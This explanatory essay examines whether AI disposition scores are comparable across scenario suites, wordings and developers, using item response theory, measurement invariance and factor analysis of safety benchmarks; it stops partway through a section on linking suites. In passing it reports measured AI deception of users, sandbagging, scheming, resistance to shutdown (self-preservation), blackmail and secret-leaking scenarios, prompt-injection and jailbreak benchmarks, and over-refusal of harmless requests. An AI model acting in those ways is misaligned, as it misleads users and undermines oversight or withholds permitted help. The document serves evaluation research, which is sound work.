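# Do AI disposition scores mean the same thing across scenario sets, prompt wordings and developers?

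## What does it mean for two tests to measure the same disposition?

Evaluators test language models for misbehaviour by placing them in scenarios where they could misbehave. For example, a tool has failed and the model must report on the result, or a user wants something that the facts rule out. One scenario provides little evidence, so evaluators use dozens or thousands and combine the outcomes into a score. They usually interpret the score as a measure of a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises (many papers write "propensity"). Under this interpretation, a deception score describes the model, and the scenarios are only a sample of the situations in which it could deceive.

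Reading the score as a description of the model assumes that two models with the same disposition have the same chance of each response, whichever developer trained them and however the evaluator worded the scenarios. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, call this condition measurement invariance and have spent decades stating and testing it for exams and questionnaires. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a young field that applies such methods to language models, and lists invariance among the principles a test must meet.

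### One model, two deception scores

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks where the model works as an agent, calling tools and editing code. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, deceived in 4.27% of the coding tasks when nothing in the task pushed it towards deception. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gave V4-Pro software work without added pressure or reward, and the model deceived in 74.17% of one type of task and 98.33% of the other.

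Either V4-Pro behaves differently in the two situations, or the suites measure different things under one name. Xu and colleagues give the agent a programming task with tests it can run, and they count deception when its statements or actions misrepresent facts it has in front of it. Liu and colleagues ask for a written answer. In their "active" tasks, the user demands something impossible, such as proof from a limited set of tests that a system has no defects. The answer counts as deceptive if the model's stated reasoning shows that it noticed the problem but the answer still presents the demand as achievable. In their "passive" tasks, the user openly asks for help in misleading somebody else, for instance by writing up a failed deployment as a success, and any substantive help counts as deception, even with a warning. A model that helps with this isn't deceiving its user, so the 98.33%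 may reflect compliance more than dishonesty.

Judging errors explain little of the gap. Both teams used a language model as judge and compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 cases; agreement was 97% for Xu and colleagues and 94% for Liu and colleagues. But each team checked the judge against its own definition of deception, so the high agreement doesn't show that both teams mean the same behaviour by "deception". *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception benchmarks, found that most of them focus on fabrication and give far less coverage to omission or to misleading wording that is partly true.

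### A response model for misbehaviour

To get further, one needs a formula for how a disposition produces behaviour. (Psychometricians call such a formula a model too; here it is always a "response model", and "model" alone means the AI.) The standard one for yes-or-no outcomes has two parameters per scenario:

P(misbehaviour) = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's disposition. A higher θ means a stronger tendency to misbehave.
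- b is the scenario's threshold, the level of θ at which misbehaviour becomes an even chance. A scenario with a low b draws misbehaviour even from models with a weak disposition.
- a is the scenario's discrimination: how steeply the probability climbs as θ passes b.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) = 0.5.

Statistical software infers θ, a and b together from a table with a row for each model, a column for each scenario and a 1 wherever the model misbehaved. θ has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually scale it so that the models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A θ of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation above the average of whichever models the analyst included.

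The discrimination parameter, *a*, is worth including because scenarios differ widely in how informative they are. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this response model to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 language models, and the fitted values of *a* varied about tenfold within every benchmark. A raw percentage gives a nearly uninformative scenario the same weight as an informative one.

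In a scenario with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, a model with θ = 0.5 misbehaves with probability σ(0), or 50%. If a new version of the scenario has b = −0.5, the probability rises to σ(1.2 × 1), or 77%, even though the model's disposition hasn't changed. A different model with θ = 1.5 would have the same 77% probability of misbehaving in the original scenario. Nobody can tell from the 77% alone whether the scenario is more tempting or the model is more deceptive.

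Different thresholds could, arithmetically, account for all of V4-Pro's jump from 4.27% to 74.17%. If we treat each suite as a single typical scenario with a = 1.2, the two thresholds would have to be about 3.5 units apart. That gap is large on a scale where most models fall between −2 and 2, but the formula allows it.

The threshold explanation can be tested. As long as every a is positive, a model with a higher θ is more likely to misbehave in every scenario, so its expected rate is higher on any suite. Two suites that measure one disposition must therefore rank the models in the same order, apart from sampling noise. The two teams had only one model in common, V4-Pro, so their rankings can't be compared. Within *DecepEval*, however, the prediction fails. When Xu and colleagues added inducements such as deadlines or rewards, V4-Pro deceived in 80.63% of tool-use tasks and 21.86% of coding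 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, from the US developer Anthropic, deceived in 36.21% and 68.10%. With the same judge and rubric, V4-Pro's rate was more than 40 points higher than Sonnet's on tool use and more than 40 points lower on coding. No choice of thresholds can produce this reversal if each model has a single θ. Either the two families of task draw on different dispositions, or some of the tasks work differently for the two developers' models.

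The sign of a disposition score depends on which response is coded as 1, so a reader who doesn't convert between codings will mistake the safest model for the least safe. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues code the safe response as 1, as do Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. In their results, a high θ means a safer model, and a high b means a scenario where even fairly safe models tend to misbehave. Converting to the opposite coding means flipping the signs of θ and b and leaving a unchanged, because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z).

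Scores can also mislead when two tests measure largely the same disposition but score it in opposite directions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues orient all eight of their benchmarks so that a higher θ means a better result. One of them, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its θ correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with the θ from two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests. All three benchmarks largely measured a model's tendency to refuse, which raised θ on those two and lowered it on OR-Bench-Hard.

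Some researchers doubt that θ is a disposition. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define a propensity by how the probability of a behaviour changes as incentives in the context change. To measure one, they argue, evaluators must first propose which features of the context matter, then vary those features and record the effect. Fitting θ involves neither step, because θ is estimated from patterns in the results. Likewise, b is a number that comes with no explanation of why one scenario tempts more than another. The paired tasks of Xu and colleagues, identical except for an added inducement, come closer to what Voudouris and colleagues want, and deception rose by an average of 41.64 percentage points from the neutral version to the induced one. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but Voudouris and colleagues also require that systems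 be comparable in their dispositions even when nobody has tested them in identical contexts. A θ that lacks invariance fails that requirement, so invariance is necessary on their account too, even if it isn't enough.

### Levels of invariance

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, gave the definition that psychometricians still use. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as

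F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of responses, ξ (xi) is the unobserved variable that the test is meant to measure, g is a group and F is the probability distribution of the responses. The formula means that once the disposition is known, also knowing the group doesn't help predict how a model will respond.

Exact invariance is a lot to ask, so analysts break it into levels. They usually do this with a factor model, a response model for graded scores such as a model's rate of deception over many runs of one scenario:

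X = α + λξ + ε

The unobserved variable ξ, called a factor, has the same role as θ. The loading λ (lambda) is how strongly the scenario's score depends on the factor, the intercept α (alpha) is the scenario's score when ξ = 0, and the residual ε (epsilon) is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain. The levels add one constraint at a time, and an analyst normally stops at the first one that fails.

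**Configural invariance** requires each group to have the same number of factors, with the same scenarios loading on each factor. The sizes of the loadings may differ. Suppose that omission and fabrication form one factor among developer A's models and two separate factors among developer B's. Then there is no single "deception" trait on which to compare the two groups. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* gives the general rule that scale scores cannot be compared without configural invariance. If it holds, the analyst may say that misbehaviour has the same structure in both groups, but this alone does not justify comparing their scores.

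**Metric invariance** also requires equal loadings across groups, so that one unit of the factor means the same in each group. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, an analysis of European survey data, this makes covariances and regression coefficients comparable. An evaluator could then ask whether deception is more closely associated with flattery among A's models than among B's.

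**Scalar invariance** adds equal intercepts, which lets readers compare levels, as most readers of a leaderboard want to do. Suppose that the deception rate is 0.20 + 0.10ξ for A's models and 0.30 + 0.10ξ for B's. The loadings match, so a ten-point gap between two of A's models represents the same difference in ξ as a ten-point gap between two of B's. But a rate of 30% means ξ = 1 for a model from A and ξ = 0 for a model from B, so the two models differ by a full unit of deceptiveness despite their equal rates.

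**Strict invariance** also requires equal residual variances, and sources disagree about whether it is necessary. *Can Online Academic Integrity Instruction Affect University Students' Perceptions*, which compared two cohorts of students, treats the first three levels as enough for comparing groups on the factors. Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance necessary for comparing constructs at all, and Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions tests requires it.

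Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the comparison is clear, because scores can be sound for comparing group averages but unsound for judging individual models. Suppose a regulator bars any model that scores above 50%, and two models from different groups have the same disposition and the same expected score of 40%. If the residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points in the first group and 15 in the second, the first model exceeds the limit about 2% of the time and the second about 25%.

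In the two-parameter response model, a corresponds to the loading, and writing the formula as σ(aθ + d) gives an intercept, d, equal to −ab. The model has no separate residual variance, because the probability of a yes-or-no outcome already determines its variance. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China and treated them as two ways to answer the same question.

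### Differential item functioning and real differences

Invariance fails in a particular scenario when groups with the same disposition respond to it at different rates. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, or DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, contrast it with impact, the literature's term for a real difference in disposition between the groups. Suppose developer B's models misbehave more often than developer A's in some scenario. This is impact if B's models are more disposed to misbehave, and DIF if B's training happened to make them more likely to misbehave in this scenario only. The observed rates may be the same in both cases.

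DIF can be uniform or non-uniform. The earlier worked example becomes uniform DIF if b is 0.5 for A's models and −0.5 for B's, with a = 1.2 for both. The log-odds of misbehaviour (the quantity inside σ) are then 1.2 higher for B's models at every level of θ. In the non-uniform case a itself differs. Let b be 0.5 for everybody, with a = 1.2 for A's models and 0.6 for B's:

| θ | A's models (a = 1.2) | B's models (a = 0.6) |
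|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 77% |

The scenario makes B look worse than A among models with a weak disposition and better than A among models with a strong one, so an average over all the models could easily show no difference between the two.

Impact and DIF can't simply be estimated together, because the responses alone can't separate them. If θ rises by some constant c for all of B's models and the intercept of every scenario for B falls by a × c, every predicted probability stays the same. Wallin and Huang give an example with five test items, all with a = 1. On the correct scale, the first three items work alike in both groups, while the fourth raises the second group's log-odds by 0.6 and the fifth by 0.8. An analyst who instead assumes that the fifth item is free of DIF will predict the same data but conclude that the second group's average trait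 is 0.8 higher, the fourth item has DIF of −0.2, and the first three have DIF of −0.8 each.

Choosing between the accounts requires an assumption. Analysts usually assume that certain scenarios, called anchors, are invariant and use them to set the common scale. Another option is to assume that most scenarios are free of DIF and choose the scale that minimizes total DIF. This recovers the correct account in this example, but it would fail if most scenarios had DIF. Procedures for finding DIF differ mainly in which assumption they use. A scenario flagged for DIF is not necessarily flawed. Wallin and Huang point out that apparent DIF can arise when the analysis leaves out a relevant dimension, which could explain the reversal between V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. If coding tasks also depend on a second disposition in which the two models differ, that difference would appear as DIF in an analysis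 with a single θ.

### Developers, framings and suites

We can ask whether a score means the same thing across developers, prompt wordings or scenario sets, and the evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another.

To compare developers, the evaluator runs models from each one on the same scenarios and checks whether a and b agree across developers. This requires many models per developer. Xu and colleagues had three from Anthropic, two each from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and one each from two others; Liu and colleagues had one from each of seven developers. Neither set was large enough to estimate a and b for each developer. Models from the same developer also provide less information than the same number of independent models would, since Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 produced nearly the same rates on every family of task. Sühr and colleagues mainly criticize the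 use of human personality tests on language models, but they also argue that invariance between language models can't be assumed, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

To compare framings, the evaluator runs the same models on reworded scenarios and treats each wording as a group. (Wu and colleagues likewise allow a "group" to be the same respondents at another time.) Because the models and their weights stay the same, a difference between wordings can't come from a different mix of models. But it is difficult to decide what has shifted, and averages can hide changes in individual models. Liu and colleagues ran every task in Chinese and in English, and the overall rates differed by less than two percentage points. Yet Qwen3.7-Max deceived 12.78 points more often in English on the active tasks, and Gemini-3.5-Flash deceived 13.33 points more often in Chinese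 on the passive ones.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) separates such effects with a response model that has one term for a language's effect on all prompts, another for a particular model's weakness in that language, and a third for the shift in a single prompt, which is the DIF. The general and prompt-specific terms can trade off against each other, just as impact and DIF do, so the scale is fixed using 40 anchor prompts that behave most alike across languages. DIF can be very common. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), between 34% and 63% of the problems tested from a multilingual mathematics benchmark showed DIF relative to English, depending on the language. Those problems test capability, so the result doesn't establish whether scenarios that probe honesty would show more or less DIF.

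To compare suites, the evaluator runs the same models on different scenarios. No scenario appears in both suites, so there is no a or b to compare, and DIF in the ordinary sense doesn't arise. Only the models that took both link the suites, and the evaluator needs enough of them to see whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 such models for their eight benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, while the factor behind refusal and the factor behind truthfulness correlated at 0.01. If the two suites that tested V4-Pro for deception are related the way HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are, the difference between its scores of 4.27% and 74.17% is largely a matter of thresholds on one scale, but if they are related the way refusal and truthfulness are, the two scores have almost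 nothing to do with each other. One shared model isn't enough to tell which is true, but running each team's remaining models through the other team's suite would be a start.

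## Do different scenario suites find the same factors?

Two studies from 2026 looked for the dispositions behind models' safety scores and found different numbers of them. Petrova and Burden, in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found one general factor behind 37 behaviours. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor fitted their eight benchmarks badly, and settled on three. One alignment score describes a model fairly well if Petrova and Burden are right, but if Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are right, it averages dispositions that have little to do with one another.

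### A general factor behind 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden assembled 904 scenarios in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction and shutdown) and scheming (covertly pursuing goals of one's own). Many are conversations in which the user pushes harder if the model resists. In one, the user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too, and if it objects again, the user mentions having raised $2 million before. The researchers tested 24 models from nine developers, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5, where 5 is the best behaviour. The scores formed a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour.

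Petrova and Burden analysed the table with principal component analysis. This method rescales each of the 37 behaviours to a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of behaviours that accounts for the most variance between models. This sum is the first component. The second is the best further sum that doesn't correlate with the first, and so on. The first component had an eigenvalue of 22.28, which means it accounted for 22.28 of the total variance of 37, or 60.2%. The second accounted for only 7.8%. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. Petrova and Burden compare this to *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

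Random numbers also have a largest component, so a component's share of the variance proves little on its own. In parallel analysis, the analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile for that rank in the random tables. For 24 models and 37 behaviours, Petrova and Burden's threshold for the largest component was 5.34, so noise alone can produce a component with 14% of the variance. Their largest component's eigenvalue was four times the threshold, and no other component passed.

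The threshold depends heavily on the size of the table. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed three agent-safety scores and two knowledge tests for 18 models. With only five columns, the threshold was 2.18, or 44% of the variance. When rank correlations were used, the largest component accounted for 40.8%, which is within the range of noise, so parallel analysis kept no factors.

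A behaviour's loading on a component is its correlation with the component. Strategic deception had one of the two highest loadings in Petrova and Burden's study, at 0.963, while sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) had only 0.232. Models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on sandbagging, so their scores differed little, and noise may account for much of the difference. The only negative loading was −0.113, for self-preservation. In the study's rubric, a high self-preservation score goes to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so the negative sign implies that models with higher general scores were slightly less supportive of human control. Petrova and Burden instead interpret it to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. The loading is weak evidence for either reading, because a correlation of −0.113 accounts for only about 1% of the variance, and with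 24 models a correlation needs to be about 0.40 in size to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted the two-parameter response model to each benchmark separately, which gave them θ values for 134 models on eight benchmarks. They then applied factor analysis to these values. Unlike principal component analysis, factor analysis includes a residual, the ε in X = α + λξ + ε, which absorbs whatever is specific to one benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that leaving out the residual means assuming that a benchmark's particular phrasing and output format don't distort its scores.

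A factor solution makes predictions, so one can measure how badly it fits. With one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings: loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Eight benchmarks have 28 correlations, and a one-factor solution has only eight loadings with which to reproduce them, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom (df). The statistic χ² adds up the misfit, and it averages about 20 if the solution is correct. Two common fit measures build on it:

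RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of models, and χ²₀ and df₀ come from a baseline in which no benchmark correlates with any other. RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) is the misfit per degree of freedom. It is 0 if the misfit is no greater than chance would produce, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.06. CFI (comparative fit index) runs from 0, meaning the fit is no better than the baseline's, to 1, and the conventional minimum is 0.95.

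The one-factor solution explained 47% of the variance and had an RMSEA of 0.32, which implies a χ² of roughly 290, when a well-fitting model would give about 20. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. This is strong evidence against one factor, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker. RMSEA stayed above 0.06 for every number of factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute to the small number of benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept three factors in the version matched to factor analysis and two in the one based on principal components. The researchers also fitted response models with several θ's directly to the individual prompts. A second θ greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fitting, and a third helped about half as much. BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, was best with two. The researchers regard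 "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How responses were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | string matching |

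OR-Bench-Hard has a loading opposite in sign to the other three benchmarks in its group because its score rises when a model answers, while theirs rise when a model refuses. Its negative correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench pull the average correlation among these three benchmarks down to −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores raises the average to 0.78. The reversal also makes the combined score much easier to estimate, since 25 selected prompts predicted the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79 before it and 0.96 after.

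The other two factors are based on two benchmarks each. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC at 0.58. A single correlation isn't enough to tell whether two benchmarks measure a shared disposition or have something else in common. The refusal and truthfulness factors have a near-zero correlation, but AHB, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles, correlates at −0.56 with TruthfulQA.

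### Why the answers differ

The choice between principal components and factor analysis explains little of the difference in how much variance the studies attribute to their largest factor. If *p* behaviours all correlate with each other at *r*, a single factor explains a share *r* of the variance, while the largest principal component explains *r* + (1 − *r*)/*p*. With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, the gap is 1.2 percentage points. With eight benchmarks it is larger, and the 47% reported by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would become roughly 54% as a principal component, which is not far from Petrova and Burden's 60.2%. The studies differ more in their second factor, which explained another 22% of the variance for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, compared with 7.8% for Petrova and Burden's second component.

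The small number of models matters more. It can't have created Petrova and Burden's general factor, which is far above the noise threshold, but it could easily have hidden other factors. The largest component left 14.72 of the 37 units of variance, so a second component would have needed more than a third of the remainder to reach the threshold of 5.34. (The proper threshold for a second component is somewhat lower, though still high.) A disposition that governed only four behaviours could never pass the threshold, because four standardized behaviours contain only four units of variance. If self-preservation belongs to a small, separate group of behaviours concerned with oversight, this analysis had almost no chance of finding it.

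Small samples can also suggest patterns that later vanish. Wang and colleagues initially had seven models, and the rankings on two of their benchmarks correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. (The parameters of individual scenarios are unstable in small samples too, which matters for comparisons between developers.)

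Perhaps long conversations bring out a general tendency to give way under pressure that single prompts don't. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response to each prompt, whereas many of Petrova and Burden's scenarios escalate over several turns. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that extended interaction isn't enough to produce a general factor. One of their benchmarks, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the data it reads, and another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task it completes. Safety on the two correlated at −0.33 across 19 models. But neither benchmark includes a user who argues with the model, so this result doesn't rule out the pressure explanation. Petrova and Burden could test it by rescoring their conversations after the first turn only and repeating the analysis.

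The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, is a more plausible cause of the general factor. If it gives higher marks to models with a certain style, all 37 scores for those models rise together, which strengthens the correlations between behaviours. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also score about 450 of the conversations. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, compared with 0.39 for GPT-5.2 and 0.35 for Gemini, so it doesn't seem to favour its own family. The check wouldn't detect a preference for a style that all three judges like, and it doesn't establish whether the general factor would remain if different judges scored different behaviours.

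Another of their results makes it more plausible that the scores reflect a general impression. Human raters and Claude gave similar overall scores, with a correlation of 0.84, but they rarely ticked the same failures from each scenario's list. Their agreement on those failures had an F1 of 0.11, where 1 is perfect. If a low mark often reflects something other than the failure the scenario was built to test, scores for different behaviours may partly repeat one overall verdict. Changing the judge can also change the measurement considerably. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts on several qualities. The largest component of their scores explained 85% of the variation for sentiment, but only 60% on average.

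Scoring may have had the opposite effect on the other study, producing too many factors. In the table above, each kind of scorer appears in only one group of benchmarks. AdvBench is grouped with Health-ORSC, a benchmark about health questions, rather than with HarmBench, which also tests whether models refuse harmful requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by string matching, which checks responses for set phrases. A model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both for that reason alone. The refusal and contextual-harm factors have a moderately high correlation of 0.65, as one would expect if they were partly one disposition scored in two ways. Rescoring AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a language-model judge would show whether the third factor still appears.

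The teams' choices of what to measure probably also explain much of the disagreement. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours don't include willingness to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, which OR-Bench-Hard measures. A cautious model scores better on many of their behaviours and worse on few. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' suite, a cluster of five harm benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.57, close to Petrova and Burden's 0.54, but the average across all eight benchmarks was only 0.10. A researcher could therefore get close to either result with the same models by adding or removing a few benchmarks.

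### Shared training and capability

A general factor might not be a disposition inside each model, even if it survived a change of judge and a broader suite. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor could arise because developers train for many behaviours at once. Anthropic's three models came first, second and fourth in their ranking, and Mistral's three came last. If Anthropic puts more work into honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation than Mistral does, those behaviours will correlate across models even if they have separate causes within each model.

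The source of the correlations may not matter for predicting an untested behaviour of another model trained in the usual way, but it matters a lot for Petrova and Burden's suggestion that training on one property may transfer to others. Rich countries tend to have both good hospitals and good schools, but building a school doesn't improve the hospitals. To find out whether alignment training transfers, a developer would need to train a model on one behaviour and measure whether its other behaviours change.

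Capability is another possible common cause. Across 19 models, Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between the general score and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many capability benchmarks. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment, but 19 models are too few for such a precise estimate. If we treat the models as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, which means capability could explain between 16% and 78% of the variance.

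If the behaviours relate to capability only through the general factor, and we take that factor's correlation of 0.72 with capability at face value, then holding capability constant lowers the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to (0.54 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or 0.36. So capability could account for a large part of the pattern but not all of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a common factor that explained 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. Scores on a safety suite will partly reflect that factor if its scenarios are easier for a capable model to handle well.

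The correlation between capability and safety isn't always positive, however. Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a capability score and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), the correlation rose from +0.08 to +0.34 with a similar expansion. Both changes were within the range of sampling error. Petrova and Burden found their correlation of 0.72 with capability using one suite and one sample of models, so it may not hold for alignment in general.

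### Internal consistency

Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 and take it as a sign that the 37 behaviours measure a common construct. Alpha is a widely used measure of internal consistency, the extent to which the parts of a test agree with each other. For standardized scores it depends only on the number of parts, *p*, and their average correlation, *r*:

α = *pr* / (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*)

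With *p* = 37 and *r* = 0.54 the formula gives 0.98, so the reported alpha adds no information beyond the average correlation that Petrova and Burden had already given. A long test can also have a high alpha without a common disposition behind it. For example, if 18 of 36 behaviours depend on one disposition and the other 18 on an unrelated one, with correlations of 0.8 within each half and 0 between the halves, the average correlation is 0.39 and alpha is 0.96. An evaluator who took that alpha as proof of a single trait would be averaging two unrelated traits.

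Wang and colleagues found similar cases in real data. When they split each of their main benchmarks into random halves, the corrected correlations between the halves were at least 0.96. Each benchmark therefore measured something consistently, but the benchmarks ranked the models differently.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and derived five scales from it. Each scale was internally consistent (alpha of at least 0.93), but the five-factor solution fit the data poorly (CFI of 0.646). On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of their actual responses.

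Findings of one factor and of several factors can both be right if the several factors correlate with each other. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that sycophancy has three facets (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) under one broader construct. Refusal strictness and contextual harm could also be facets of one construct, given their correlation of 0.65, but this explanation doesn't fit refusal strictness and truthfulness, which are almost unrelated.

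### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Counting factors isn't enough to establish that two suites agree, because two analyses could each find one factor and give it different content. The usual way to compare them is Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ (phi). If *x* and *y* are the loadings of the same behaviours in two analyses, then

φ = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two factors' lists of loadings, and it equals 1 when the lists are proportional. Researchers commonly regard values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and values of 0.95 or more as equivalence.

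Those bands can overstate similarity. Suppose fabrication, omission, flattery and sabotage have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 in one suite, and 0.7, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 in another. The sum of the products is 1.30, the sums of squares are 1.50 and 1.53, and φ = 1.30/√(1.50 × 1.53) = 0.86. This counts as fair similarity, although flattery is central to the factor in the first suite and marginal in the second, while sabotage is the reverse. An ordinary correlation between the two lists would be only 0.14. Tucker's coefficient is much higher because it doesn't subtract the average loading first, so it can be high for any two lists of mostly positive numbers, even if their order differs.

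General factors are especially prone to this because nearly all their loadings are positive. Suppose another suite gave every behaviour the same positive loading, including self-preservation, the one behaviour that Petrova and Burden single out as an exception. The coefficient between those loadings and Petrova and Burden's 37 would be 0.955, which is high enough to be taken for equivalence even though the two suites differ on self-preservation.

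*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) notes that the conventional bands aren't calibrated against any distribution. Its analysis, like many others, rotates one solution towards the other before comparing them. With six factors, the rotation has 15 free parameters and could hide real differences between the solutions.

A permutation test avoids the arbitrary bands. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares language models' survey answers with people's, shuffles the item labels in one set of loadings 500 times and counts how often the shuffled loadings match the other set at least as well as the real ones do. In the four-behaviour example, 8 of the 24 possible orders give a coefficient of 0.86 or more, so a match at that level is no evidence that the suites measure the same factor.

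Contreras reports coefficients of at least 0.957 between two halves of the data, but both halves came from repeated runs of the same 25 models. The coefficients show that these models answered consistently, but other models might not produce the same factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the coefficient for the verbosity factor fell to 0.611, so one developer's models can change a factor substantially.

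Tucker's coefficient requires the same behaviours in both analyses, because it multiplies the two loadings of each behaviour. It can't be calculated here because Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours don't correspond to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks. Pairing "harmful content" in one study with HarmBench in the other would assume part of what the comparison is supposed to test. However, about 18 of Petrova and Burden's 24 models also appear in the other study. Correlating these models' general alignment scores with their scores on the three factors would test more directly whether the suites agree.

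## Can a disposition estimated on one suite be carried over to another?

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter response model separately to six safety benchmarks. Each fit sets its own zero and unit, so a model with θ = 1 on two of the benchmarks hasn't necessarily shown the same level of safety on both. To carry a score from one suite to another, an evaluator has to put both suites on one scale, which psychometricians call linking, and also establish that they measure the same disposition. Linking is mostly arithmetic, and a successful link is very little evidence that the suites measure the same disposition.

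### Ways to link two suites

In a shared-scenario design, two groups of models take different suites that have some scenarios in common. Each common scenario gets a threshold on both scales, and the evaluator looks for the conversion that makes the two sets of thresholds agree. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a version that can add new prompts to an existing scale. A panel of reference models first answers a fixed set of prompts, and a simplified response model, in which all prompts discriminate equally, gives each one a threshold on that scale. The fixed set may contain too few informative prompts for a future model that is much stronger or weaker than the panel, so the method generates more near that model's limit.

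The conversion depends on the assumption that the common scenarios work the same way for both groups. One way to choose these scenarios is to pick the most stable ones. To compare languages, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used the quarter of problems whose difficulty ranking varied least from language to language, so it did not have to assume that models are equally able in every language.

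In a shared-model design, the same models complete both suites, which have no scenarios in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used this design to link separately fitted parts of a benchmark, with 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. The design suits language models because they can complete any number of suites without fatigue or memory of earlier suites affecting their answers.

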